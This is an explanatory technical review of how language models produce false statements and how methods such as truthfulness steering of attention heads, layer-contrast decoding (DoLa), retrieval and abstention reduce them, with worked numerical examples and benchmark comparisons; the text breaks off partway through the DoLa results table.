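# Combining truthfulness steering and layer-contrast decoding with retrieval and citation checking to reduce hallucination

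## Why models state falsehoods and what can correct them

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one word at a time. It writes just as fluently when the content is wrong. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a fluent statement that is false or that the model's source does not support. Alansari and Luqman (2025) define the term in much the same way in *Large Language Models Hallucination*.

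Methods for reducing falsehoods work either inside the model or outside it. Internal interventions change the model's activations as it writes, or change how it picks the next word from them, but they add no new facts. External verification uses documents or databases, either beforehand, to give the model material to draw on, or afterwards, to check its claims and citations. Whether it makes sense to combine the two depends on why the model produced a given falsehood.

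### One question, three ways to get it wrong

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of where the rock band Oasis played its first gig, which was the Boardwalk club. A model can get this wrong because training never fixed the fact in its parameters. It can also hold the fact and still write something else. Or the user may have pasted in a history of the band that names the club, and the model answers from memory instead of using it. These errors look the same to the user, who sees a wrong venue stated confidently.

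These failures need different corrections. If the model never learned the fact, the fact has to come from retrieval (finding a relevant document and placing it in the prompt) or more training. If the model did learn it, editing the model's internal state may be enough to bring it out. *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024) pairs causes with corrections in this way and adds a middle case, in which the right answer is one of several candidates and the model has no clear preference. Declining to answer looks more promising in that case than an internal edit. If the model ignores a passage in the prompt, another search would only return what is already there, so it is more useful to give the passage more weight during writing or compare the finished answer with it.

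Some ignorance is unavoidable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, produces errors even when that text contains none. Their argument turns the model into a classifier: call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold, and invalid otherwise. The rate at which the model generates errors then obeys

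error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts and δ is a calibration gap that pre-training tends to keep small. Birthdays show why this bites. No pattern separates a right birthday from a wrong one, so misclassification is high, and each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so |V|/|E| is small. In a simplified setting the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least a fifth of them wrong. Capitals of countries turn up over and over, and models rarely miss them. All of this concerns a model fresh from pre-training. Later training can teach it to decline, and the theorem does not rule that out.

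For well-documented facts, though, strong models now state falsehoods less often because they lack the fact than because they fail to recall it. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and graded more than four million answers. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually reproduce it when given the original text leading up to it, and as known only if the model usually answered all four questions about it correctly. Two of the questions went in one direction (where did the band first play?) and two in the other (which band first played there?). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% when they had to answer immediately.

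That second figure somewhat overstates the problem, since a fact counts as a failure if the model misses just one of four questions. But missing knowledge does not easily explain the pattern of failures. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from popular pages and 94.5% of facts from obscure ones, but it directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and only 63.3% of the encoded obscure ones. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones when the models had to produce the answer, but not when the answer appeared among multiple choices.

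Studies of models' internal states also suggest that a model can encode the right answer and still give a wrong one. Some of these studies use a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's internal numbers. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), probes on five models often picked out the right answer when the model's own output was wrong, and editing the internal numbers while the model ran narrowed the gap. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which a model ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate but never produced it in 1,000 attempts. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) uses internal states to tell whether a model erred because it lacked the knowledge or despite having it, and *HACK* (2025) finds both kinds of error across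 several models and datasets.

This is the strongest argument for internal interventions, but it needs two qualifications. First, a probe that can read the answer shows that the model contains the information, not that an intervention will make the model use it. Second, reasoning before answering can also recover such information. When Calderon and colleagues let models do this, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed on only 11–12% of facts, and across the models built for such reasoning, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. If an internal intervention is tested on a model that answers immediately, some of the errors it corrects may be ones that a little reasoning would also have fixed.

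To test whether models ignore passages they are given, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, first identified what each model consistently answered from memory. They then wrote passages that agreed with or contradicted that answer and instructed the models to use only the passage. GPT-5.2 still lost about 31 points of accuracy when an implausible passage contradicted its memory. One such passage attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party, so the figure is better read as a stress test result than as the rate at which models ignore real documents.

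The same experiments also showed the opposite failure. When instructed to answer from memory, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradictory one, and 71.8% with an absurd one. A correction that only makes a model rely more on its documents will therefore fix some errors and cause others.

Some hallucinations do not fit these cases. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) separates knowledge-based errors from logic-based ones, in which the model draws an invalid conclusion. A correct passage about Oasis will not correct an invalid conclusion that the model draws from it.

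### From prompt to word

Almost all current language models are transformers, and the corrections are easiest to understand as changes made at different points while a transformer turns a prompt into words.

Suppose the prompt is "Oasis played their first gig at the". Software splits it into words and pieces of words ("word" covers both below) and looks up a long list of numbers for each. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Every layer does two things at every word position. A step called attention looks back over the earlier positions and pulls in a weighted mixture of what they contain. A small network then transforms the result. The layer adds both contributions to the list it received and passes the sum upward:

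new list = old list + attention's contribution + network's contribution

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. By the late layers, the activation at the final "the" can carry information from "Oasis", "first" and "gig", even though the word itself means almost nothing.

At the top, the model turns the activation at the last position into a score for every word in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores z into probabilities:

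p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)), summing over all words v

A decoding rule then takes the most probable word or draws one at random according to the probabilities. The chosen word is added to the text, and the process repeats for the next word. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains to life scientists that the model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts.

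Retrieval acts before any of this happens. It finds a passage about the band and adds it to the prompt, where attention can draw on it. Steering acts in the middle layers by changing the activation h to h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α sets the strength. In truthfulness steering, v separates the model's activations on true statements from those on false ones.

Layer contrast acts at the word scores. It reads out a prediction from an earlier layer as well as the final one and prefers words whose probability grew in between. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, gives a general form for methods of this type:

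score(w) = a · log p₊(w) − b · log p₋(w)

Here p₊ is the preferred prediction (for layer contrast, the final layer's), p₋ is the prediction it is compared with, and a and b are weights. The rule usually applies only to words that are already plausible under p₊, because otherwise a word could score highest just because its p₋ is tiny.

A claim check waits until the text exists. It takes a finished statement, compares it with evidence, and keeps, revises or removes it.

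The effect of steering depends on when the edit is applied. Models normally store intermediate results for earlier words and compute only the newest position. An edit to the last position of the prompt therefore directly affects only the first word of the answer, and it affects later words through what the model has stored or already written. An edit repeated at each new position directly affects every word. Huang treats these as different interventions even when the direction is identical, which seems right because a wrong name in the third word of an answer tends to shape everything after it.

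### True to the world, or true to the passage

Huang's review opens with a passage that names the previous holder of an office, and a user asks who holds the office today. A model that copies the name from the passage is faithful (its answer agrees with the document) but factually wrong. If the model gives the current name from memory instead, it is factually right, but the passage doesn't support its answer. If the user asks who held the office according to the document, the old name is correct.

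Factuality is agreement with the facts of the world, while faithfulness is agreement with the document the model was given, even if the document is wrong. An answer can also be unfaithful without contradicting the document. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which may well be true but is not in the source.

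Papers report gains in either faithfulness to a source or factual accuracy as reductions in hallucination, but the two can move in opposite directions. If a retrieved passage contains a wrong date, that date may be the word in the answer that depends most on the passage, so a method that amplifies the passage's influence makes the answer more faithful but less true. This is a defect when the user asks about the present, though it may be what they want in a contract summary.

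### Counting errors when a model may decline

A model that can say "I don't know" needs more than one number to describe it. Accuracy, in the usual sense, is the share of all questions it answers correctly. Coverage is the share it answers at all. The error rate can refer to answered questions or to all questions, and the two are linked:

error per question = coverage × error among answered questions

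OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, can measure these quantities because its grader marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*). OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for two of the company's small models. The last two rows below are calculated from these results by division.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
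| Coverage | 99% | 48% |
| Correct, of all questions | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 75% | 26% |
| Correct, of answered questions | 24% | 46% |
| Wrong, of answered questions | 76% | 54% |

The newer model was nearly twice as accurate as o4-mini on the questions each answered, but it gave slightly fewer right answers overall. It improved at choosing when to answer, which is a real improvement. If o4-mini had declined at random until it answered only 48% of questions, it would have been right on about 12% of all questions and wrong on 36%, and its error rate among answered questions would not have changed. When a study reports only accuracy among answered questions, a gain could come from better knowledge, better choices about when to answer, or both.

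Plain accuracy has the opposite defect, since it puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-thinking-mini. Kalai and colleagues argue that such scoring rewards guessing, and propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer in advance. If a correct answer earns one point, declining earns none and an error loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). For a penalty of 3, that threshold is 75%. On the figures above, a penalty of 0.05 is enough to put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple correction on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. This reduced both wrong and right answers, so it would have lowered the models' scores on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

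Rankings by hallucination rate can mislead in the opposite direction, because a model can score well by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,000 questions to test factual recall and whether models recognize gaps in their knowledge. On the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. It is unlikely to know more than frontier models do, so it most likely declines to answer almost every question. The same caution applies to news claims such as the one in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) that Gemini 4 Carbon is the frontier model least likely to hallucinate. Without a coverage figure, readers cannot tell how much of such a lead comes from knowledge.

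Most of the evidence on corrections comes from a few kinds of test:

- TruthfulQA measures whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions; its open-ended version scores informativeness separately from truth.
- FActScore splits a long answer into single facts and measures the share that a knowledge source supports, a share that a model can raise by leaving out the difficult ones.
- Open-domain question answering measures whether a model gives the accepted answer to a factual question that arrives without a passage, from memory or with the help of search.

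Even a sound benchmark score reflects only a method's net effect, so methods with the same score can have very different repair rates (the share of wrong answers made right) and harm rates (the share of right answers made wrong).

### Who can apply which correction

Huang sorts the methods into five families by what they change.

| Family | What it changes | Access it typically needs | Works in the review |
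|---|---|---|---|
| Input evidence | The passages in the prompt | Text | 11 |
| Internal states | Activations, as in steering | Activations | 48 |
| Token scores | The scores behind the next word | Word scores; for layer contrast, also the readouts of earlier layers | 23 |
| Claim revision | Statements in a finished draft | Text | 5 |
| Answer policy | Whether to answer, and how much to assert | Text | 3 |

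The other 26 works are benchmarks, surveys and foundational works. The counts reflect Huang's interest in steering, so they should not be read as representative of the field. The families also overlap. For example, a system that retrieves a passage and later checks its draft belongs to two of them.

In practice, the access each method requires, listed in the access column, largely determines who can use it. A company that sells a closed model typically lets customers only send and receive text. A customer can put a search engine before that model and a claim checker after it, but only the developer can add a direction to its activations or compare its layers. Anyone with suitable hardware can do either with an open-weight model, whose parameters are available for download.

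These methods also require more than access. Some steering methods need labeled examples to estimate a direction, search services charge for queries, and methods that compare two predictions may have to run the model twice for every word.

Outside researchers have therefore tested steering and layer contrast mostly on open-weight models, many of them small, which store fewer facts than frontier models. Calderon and colleagues found that the open-weight Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the Wikipedia facts they tested at one billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion, compared with 2–5% for GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Both methods have less stored knowledge to bring out in a small model, so a weak result there may understate what they could do in a large one. A strong result may not carry over either, if the large model already recovers the same facts by reasoning.

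## Steering activations toward truthful directions

If a model encodes a fact but fails to recall it, shifting its activations might help it produce the fact. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that later work on truthfulness steering keeps extending or using as a baseline. Its experiments used LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model from Meta, and TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. A probe on the model's activations distinguished true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the model's own accuracy at writing true answers. This gap overstates the model's hidden knowledge, since a probe choosing between two labels would get about half of them right by guessing, but it was large enough to make an intervention worth trying.

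### The method, step by step

The method edits attention heads. Each layer divides its attention step among several heads that work in parallel, and each head produces a short list of numbers. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads across 32 layers.

1. Collect activations. TruthfulQA's 817 questions come with several true and false answers each, which makes 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. The researchers run every pair through the model and record each head's output at the last word.
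2. Train a probe on each head to classify the pairs as true or false. In LLaMA-7B many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%.
3. Keep the heads whose probes did best on held-out pairs (48 of them in LLaMA-7B) and leave the rest alone.
4. For each selected head, average the outputs for true answers and the outputs for false answers, and subtract the second average from the first. Scaled to length one, this difference is the truthful direction θ. The standard deviation σ of the head's outputs along θ sets a natural unit for the push.
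5. While the model writes, add the push to each selected head's output o at every new word:

o′ = o + α · σ · θ

The strength α is the same for all heads. After the push, each layer processes its heads' outputs as usual. The push is the same for every question, so a developer can store it as a constant in the model's parameters, where it adds almost no computation.

Suppose a head outputs two numbers. It gives (10, 4) and (2, −4) for two true answers, and (4, 4) and (−4, −4) for two false ones. The true answers average (6, 0) and the false ones (0, 0), so the difference is (6, 0) and θ is (1, 0). The four outputs along θ are 10, 2, 4 and −4, with a standard deviation of 5. With α = 2, the push is 2 × 5 × (1, 0) = (10, 0). If the head outputs (1, 3) at the first word of a new answer and (−2, 1) at the next, the edit changes them to (11, 3) and (8, 1).

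Li and colleagues chose α = 15 for LLaMA-7B. In the example, that would add 75 to a number whose two averages are only 6 apart. The method changes few heads, but it pushes their activations far outside their normal range.

### The original results

The best-known result is for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, whose TruthfulQA score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Li and colleagues call this score truthfulness in their abstract, but it is the product of the benchmark's separate scores for truth and informativeness, so a model cannot raise it just by declining to answer.

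| Model | True × informative | True | Multiple choice | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 43.5% | 31.6 → 49.1% | 25.7 → 25.9% | 2.16 → 2.48 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1% | 32.7 → 66.6% | 27.8 → 31.9% | 2.56 → 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0% | 55.6 → 88.6% | 33.3 → 38.9% | 2.63 → 3.36 |

The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text. For LLaMA-7B, a loss of 2.16 corresponds to choosing among about nine equally likely next words, and 2.48 to about twelve. Vicuna, another model built on LLaMA, got much worse, going from about 14 words to about 29. Its informativeness, calculated by dividing the first column by the second, also fell from roughly 93% to 84%.

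The multiple-choice column measures whether the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false ones. It barely changed for LLaMA-7B and rose only four points for Alpaca. Steering therefore changed what the models wrote much more than how they ranked fixed answers. For LLaMA-7B, putting example questions with true answers in the prompt did better than steering, at 49.5%, and combining the two reached 51.4%.

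A separate run on LLaMA-7B, with more questions for estimating directions, compared several steering directions, each at its best strength. The difference of means raised the combined score from 30.5% to 42.3% and the loss to 2.41. A random direction reached only 31.2%, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the gain. The trained probe's weights reached 34.8%, which suggests that the direction a probe uses to recognize truth is a poor one for steering.

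Steering along the same directions also raised accuracy somewhat on other tests. It rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on the trivia set TriviaQA. In both tests, the model only had to rate the true answer above a plausible false one written by GPT-4, not produce the answer itself. When strong models fail on facts they encode, they now fail most often at producing the answer.

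### The same recipe on newer models

In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran the original method on later models and tested a better way to choose heads. The scores below are the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model gives the single correct option the highest probability.

| Model | Unsteered | Original method | Heads chosen by REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.5% | 27.4% | 34.3% |
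| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 28.5% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.4% | 35.0% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6% | 36.7% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2% | 24.5% | 44.4% |

The original method lowered this score on the two newest models, and by a lot on Qwen2.5, though a second multiple-choice score rose slightly on Llama-3.1. Zhan and colleagues think the drops are probably because these models' changed architecture lets groups of heads share part of their computation, so it may no longer be possible to edit one head cleanly on its own.

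REAL replaces the linear probe with a more flexible test. For each head, it trains a small network to compress the head's output into a short sequence of symbols, so that sequences for true answers are similar to each other and different from those for false answers. Two more small models learn which sequences are typical of true and false answers. The better these models separate held-out true answers from false ones, the higher the head ranks and the more strongly REAL steers it. The steering direction is still the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the 48 heads chosen this way hardly overlap with the 48 chosen by linear probes.

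REAL's advertised gain of up to 81.5% over the original method comes from that Qwen model, where the original method had made results worse. Compared with no steering, the gain is 4.2 points, which is smaller than the nearly nine points on LLaMA-7B. In an open-ended test on the same Qwen model, with GPT-5 mini as judge, the combined score for truth and informativeness was 17% without steering, 15% with the original method and 32% with REAL.

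Performance is as sensitive to steering strength as to the choice of heads. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the original method's score peaked at 35.2% with α = 10 and fell to 21.9% with α = 30, well below the unsteered model's. Steering all 1,024 heads lowered the score to 17.8%.

### Letting the question set the push

Using the same steering strength for every question is crude. In *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression*, Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that models answered different questions correctly at different strengths, and some at none. Their method, LITO, has the model answer each question five times, with the strength α set to 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. A small recurrent network reads the model's internal states for the five answers in order and predicts which are correct. LITO returns the most confident answer among those predicted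 to be correct, or "I have no comment" if there are none.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues scored LITO with the square root of truthfulness times accuracy, where declining to answer counts as truthful but not as accurate. On Natural Questions, LITO raised Llama-2-13B-Chat's score from 32.7 to 41.5. The best single steering strength, chosen with hindsight, reached 33.9. A much simpler rule, which took the most confident of the five steered answers and declined if its confidence was below 0.6, reached 38.9. So most of the improvement came from letting the model decline. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that LITO gives up some accuracy for truthfulness. It also takes five times as long to answer. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, it raised each Llama-2 model's score by less than a point.

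Later methods adjust more than the steering strength. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization*, train one component to choose which attention heads to edit for each question and another to adjust the direction. This raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's combined TruthfulQA score from 62.0% to 85.1%. *IDEEA* (2026) avoids this training by clustering activations and choosing a direction to match the input, and reports that this prevents the collapse into refusals that can occur under the original method. These gains are large, but TruthfulQA, the benchmark that has shaped this line of work since 2023, mostly tests popular myths, and training data that includes a myth usually includes its correction. This makes the benchmark unusually favorable to steering, which can only bring out information the model already contains.

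### Training the push into the weights

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) use steering to teach a model when to decline. Their method, CASAL, asks the model each training question ten times. A question counts as known if at least seven answers are right and as unknown if at least seven are wrong. At one chosen layer, the method averages the activations at the end of the question for each group and takes the difference. It then sets a target for every question:

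- for an unknown question, target = activation + α · (unknown average − known average)
- for a known question, target = activation + α · (known average − unknown average)

Finally, CASAL trains part of that single layer to produce the targets directly, so the model needs no activation edits while it runs. With 640 training examples, it matched or beat standard fine-tuning methods that used 12,800.

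On held-out questions from PopQA, a dataset about entities of varying popularity, CASAL reduced the share of unknown questions that the model attempted from 74% to 23%. The model declined known questions about as often as before (19% against 18%), but its accuracy on them fell from 91% to 84%. Scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and scientific reasoning hardly changed. All the hallucination tests used short answers, and Yang and colleagues list long answers and reasoning models as open questions.

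CASAL removes the need to run steering code, because a company can ship the edited weights. It also changes the aim of steering by using a direction that separates questions the model can answer from questions it can't, so the gain comes from choosing when to answer.

### Why a direction that predicts truth need not cause it

In the two-number example, the first number alone separates true from false answers poorly, because one false answer has a 4 and one true answer has only a 2. Subtracting the second number from the first gives 6 for both true answers and 0 for both false ones, so the probe direction (1, −1) separates them perfectly. The second number averages zero for both true and false answers, and subtracting it only cancels variation unrelated to truth.

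Now suppose the later layers use the first number to select an answer. A push of length 10 along (1, 0) raises that number by 10. A push of the same length along the probe's direction raises it by only about 7 and lowers the second number by the same amount, which may have side effects.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They built a range of directions between the two extremes:

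w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how activations vary within the true group and within the false group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ makes full use of Σ and gives a good probe, while at a very large λ, Σ has almost no effect and the result is the plain difference of means. In the example, these are (1, −1) and (1, 0). To keep the comparison fair, they adjusted each push so that it changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount.

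The best probes ranked a true answer above a false one 96–97% of the time. When used for steering, they shifted the model's preference toward true answers only 21–64% as far as the difference of means did, and no direction in the range clearly beat the difference of means. This agrees with Li and colleagues' results on LLaMA-7B three years earlier. The test measures a shift in preference between given answers, so even a large shift may not change the answer the model writes.

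A probe can also succeed by picking up something that merely accompanies truth in the test data, such as a confident style. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a survey of work from one workshop series, cites a case in which probes that seemed to distinguish kinds of reasoning were responding to the format of the task. Huang recommends three controls: matched statements with the labels reversed, paraphrases that keep the fact, and random pushes of the same size. The evidence is better still if pushing the activations one way makes the model judge true statements false, and pushing them the other way makes it judge false statements true.

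### Seven models and no corrections

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) report the clearest negative result in *Detection Without Correction*. They gave 500 TriviaQA questions to two GPT-2 models, four Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They then steered each model at six strengths, from −3 to +3 standard deviations, and found that no wrong answers became right in any model at any strength.

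This is weaker evidence against Inference-Time Intervention than it looks. Roy and colleagues shifted activations in one layer, only at the end of the prompt, whereas the original method shifts dozens of heads across several layers at every word. Their shifts were probably also much smaller, though the two scales are not directly comparable. Roy and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the direction has no causal role or the shift was badly calibrated. They also used a difference of means, computed after discarding the activations' minor variations, so the weakness of probe weights as a direction does not explain the failure.

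The exact zero is also strange. Based on the reported accuracies, the seven models together gave roughly 2,400 wrong answers, and almost any disturbance large enough to change many answers should correct a few of those by luck. The pushes probably changed few answers, or changed them in ways that had little to do with the right one. Counting the changed answers and testing a random direction for comparison would help determine which. The result does show that a simple push along a direction that predicts errors may do nothing useful. *From Interpretability to Control* cites another 2026 study with a similar finding, in which edits to a single layer easily corrupted factual recall but rarely repaired it.

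Roy and colleagues also compared probes with a much simpler detector, the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its own answer. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a right and a wrong answer in the correct order, where chance is 0.5. Confidence scored higher in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The abstract reports the largest gap as 0.157, for Pythia-6.9B, but the table, which is the better guide, gives 0.660 for the probe and 0.761 for confidence, a gap of 0.101. For Qwen2.5-7B, the table gives 0.671 for the probe and 0.752 for confidence.

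One advantage of a probe is that it can run before the model writes anything, so a system can search for evidence first. But the signal at that point was modest (0.630 for Qwen2.5-7B).

### Damage to answers that were already right

Adding a constant steering vector also affects answers that were already right. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026), which tried to make models give the same facts in different languages, steering sharply reduced the inconsistencies it targeted. But it also changed answers about ordinary subjects more than any other method tested, often for the worse. Small trained add-ons changed them least. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) attributes similar damage in reasoning to overlap between the activations of correct and incorrect steps. Because of this overlap, a difference-of-means edit can push a correct step toward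 an error.

*Search for Truth from Reasoning* recommends a direction closer to that of a good probe. This may be compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's results, despite the apparent contradiction. In the reasoning study, the direction also determines how strongly to intervene at each step, which requires an accurate measure of the current state. A system could use a probe to decide when to intervene and the difference of means to set the steering direction.

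Sadeghi and Becker tried this combination with a direction toward "unknown", which makes a model more likely to decline. On PopQA, steering only the questions flagged by a probe kept 65–95% of the refusals that steering added on uncertain errors. It cut the share of correct answers lost to refusals from 7 points to 2 in Llama, but barely reduced it in Gemma. None of these tests included a document in the prompt, so they don't show whether steering makes a model less faithful to one.

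### What no direction can supply

Suppose a model never learned the birthdays of two obscure chemists. Inference-Time Intervention adds the same numbers to the same heads for both questions, so those numbers cannot supply both dates. They can only change the balance among candidate answers that come from the model's own parameters, and those parameters don't favor the right dates. Li and colleagues accordingly limited their claim to mistakes in which the model in some sense "knows" the answer.

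A method that computes a new steering adjustment for each question is more flexible, but it still works from activations the model produced without the fact. If the method's trained components had memorized the birthdays from their training data, that would be ordinary learning in a different part of the system.

When a model lacks a fact, the most steering can usefully do is get it to decline to answer, and even this works better on some errors than others. Sadeghi and Becker had each model answer every PopQA question once normally and five more times with random sampling. They called an error uncertain if the model rarely repeated it, and confident if it gave the same wrong answer at least four times in five. Steering toward "unknown" raised refusals on uncertain errors by 44 points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. On confident errors, which a user is least likely to catch by asking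 again, it raised refusals by only 5, 4 and 2 points.

They also looked at wrong answers where at least one of the five samples had been right, so the model could evidently produce the correct answer. Steering toward "unknown" corrected 11% of these in Llama and 3% in each of the other two models. A random push with an equal side effect corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. The groups were small, with between 33 and 71 questions. The direction was meant to produce refusals, so this is not a test of truthfulness steering, but the random pushes give a baseline for one. When two answers are nearly tied inside a model, almost any push can occasionally tip it to the right one, so a method said to recover knowledge has to correct more answers than a random push does.

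## Contrasting the model's layers during decoding

Unlike steering, which changes the model's computation, layer contrast changes only the choice of the next word. Its basic form needs no truth labels or trained probe.

### Reading a prediction out of an early layer

A transformer computes its word scores by rescaling the last layer's activation and multiplying it by a large matrix. Activations have the same length at every layer, so the same two steps work on any of them. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. Researchers call this readout the logit lens (a logit is a word's score). *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes how these predictions typically go from diffuse in the early layers to sharp at the end. It also describes the tuned lens, a refinement that applies a learned correction to each early activation and gives better-calibrated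 predictions.

In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) applied the plain readout to LLaMA-7B's layers as the model wrote that Wole Soyinka was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, in 1986. The predictions for "was", "the" and phrases copied from the question barely changed after the middle layers, while those for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few. A larger count on 3,250 examples showed a similar pattern. For 76% of ordinary words, the readout that differed most from the final one came from the very bottom of the model, before any layer had acted. This was true of only 36% of names, and for more than half of names the most different readout came from a layer in the upper part of the model. Chuang and colleagues inferred that the upper layers add factual knowledge, and that subtracting an earlier layer's prediction from the final one would emphasize that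 knowledge.

### Choosing one word with DoLa

DoLa, short for "Decoding by Contrasting Layers", repeats four steps for every word.

1. Read out a prediction qⱼ from each candidate early layer j, along with the usual prediction q_N from the last layer.
2. Pick the early layer M whose prediction differs most from the last layer's. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½ KL(q_N‖m) + ½ KL(qⱼ‖m), where m is the average of the two predictions and KL(p‖m) = Σ p(w) log(p(w)/m(w)). It is zero when the predictions are identical.
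3. Discard every word whose probability in the last layer is less than α times that of the last layer's top word. DoLa uses α = 0.1.
4. Score the remaining words and convert the scores to probabilities in the usual way:

score(w) = log q_N(w) − log q_M(w)

The conversion undoes the logarithm, so each surviving word's final probability is proportional to q_N(w)/q_M(w), the factor by which its probability changed between the two layers. After step 3, the word's last-layer probability affects the result only through this ratio.

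Chuang and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is probable at every layer, while the probability of "Olympia", the right answer, rises in the later layers. The calculation below uses made-up numbers and a three-word vocabulary.

| Word | Early layer | Last layer | Growth | Contrast without step 3 | Contrast with step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.9000 | 0.54 | × 0.6 | 1% | 12% |
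| Olympia | 0.0999 | 0.45 | × 4.5 | 4% | 88% |
| umbrella | 0.0001 | 0.01 | × 100 | 95% | 0% |

Ordinary decoding would write "Seattle", while DoLa writes "Olympia". DoLa would have written "umbrella" if step 3 had not removed it, because its probability of 0.01 is below the cutoff of 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.054.

### What the plausibility limit does

Without step 3, the contrast would often pick nonsense. LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, most of which have a tiny probability at both layers. If the probability of just one of these happened to grow by a large enough factor between the layers, the contrast would pick it.

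The contrast can also reject easy words. Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.95 in both the middle layers and the final layer. The growth factor for "the" is 1, so another word that rose from 0.001 to 0.02, a factor of 20, would be chosen instead. The limit prevents this by excluding every word with a final probability below 0.095, which leaves only "the".

This protection also prevents DoLa from correcting some errors. If the last layer gives its top word a probability above 1/(1 + α), or about 91%, the other words have too little probability between them for any one to pass the limit, so DoLa must keep the top word even if it is wrong.

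Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa with and without the limit. On FACTOR, where a model has to rate the correct continuation of a news passage above three false ones, removing the limit lowered Pythia-6.9B's score from 46% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Removing it made little difference for most of the other models, and it often raised scores on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. These last two results are weak evidence against the limit in ordinary writing, because both tests use fixed answers. The model can't insert an implausible word such as "umbrella" into a fixed answer, but the limit can sharply lower the score of a true answer that contains one unexpected word.

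DoLa's performance also depends on the range of layers it can select from. Chuang and colleagues split each model's layers into two to four ranges and used validation data to pick one. The upper layers worked better for TruthfulQA, and the lower ones for FACTOR and reasoning tasks. Picking the early layer at random usually did worse than using no contrast. Chuang and colleagues also penalized repeated words, because DoLa tended to repeat earlier sentences in long chains of reasoning.

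### The original results

Chuang and colleagues tested the four original LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. On open-ended TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose for every model, by 12 to 17 points, with the largest rise for LLaMA-33B.

| LLaMA-33B's answers | Ordinary decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 31.7% | 49.1% |
| True but uninformative | 30.8% | 7.3% |
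| False | 37.5% | 43.6% |

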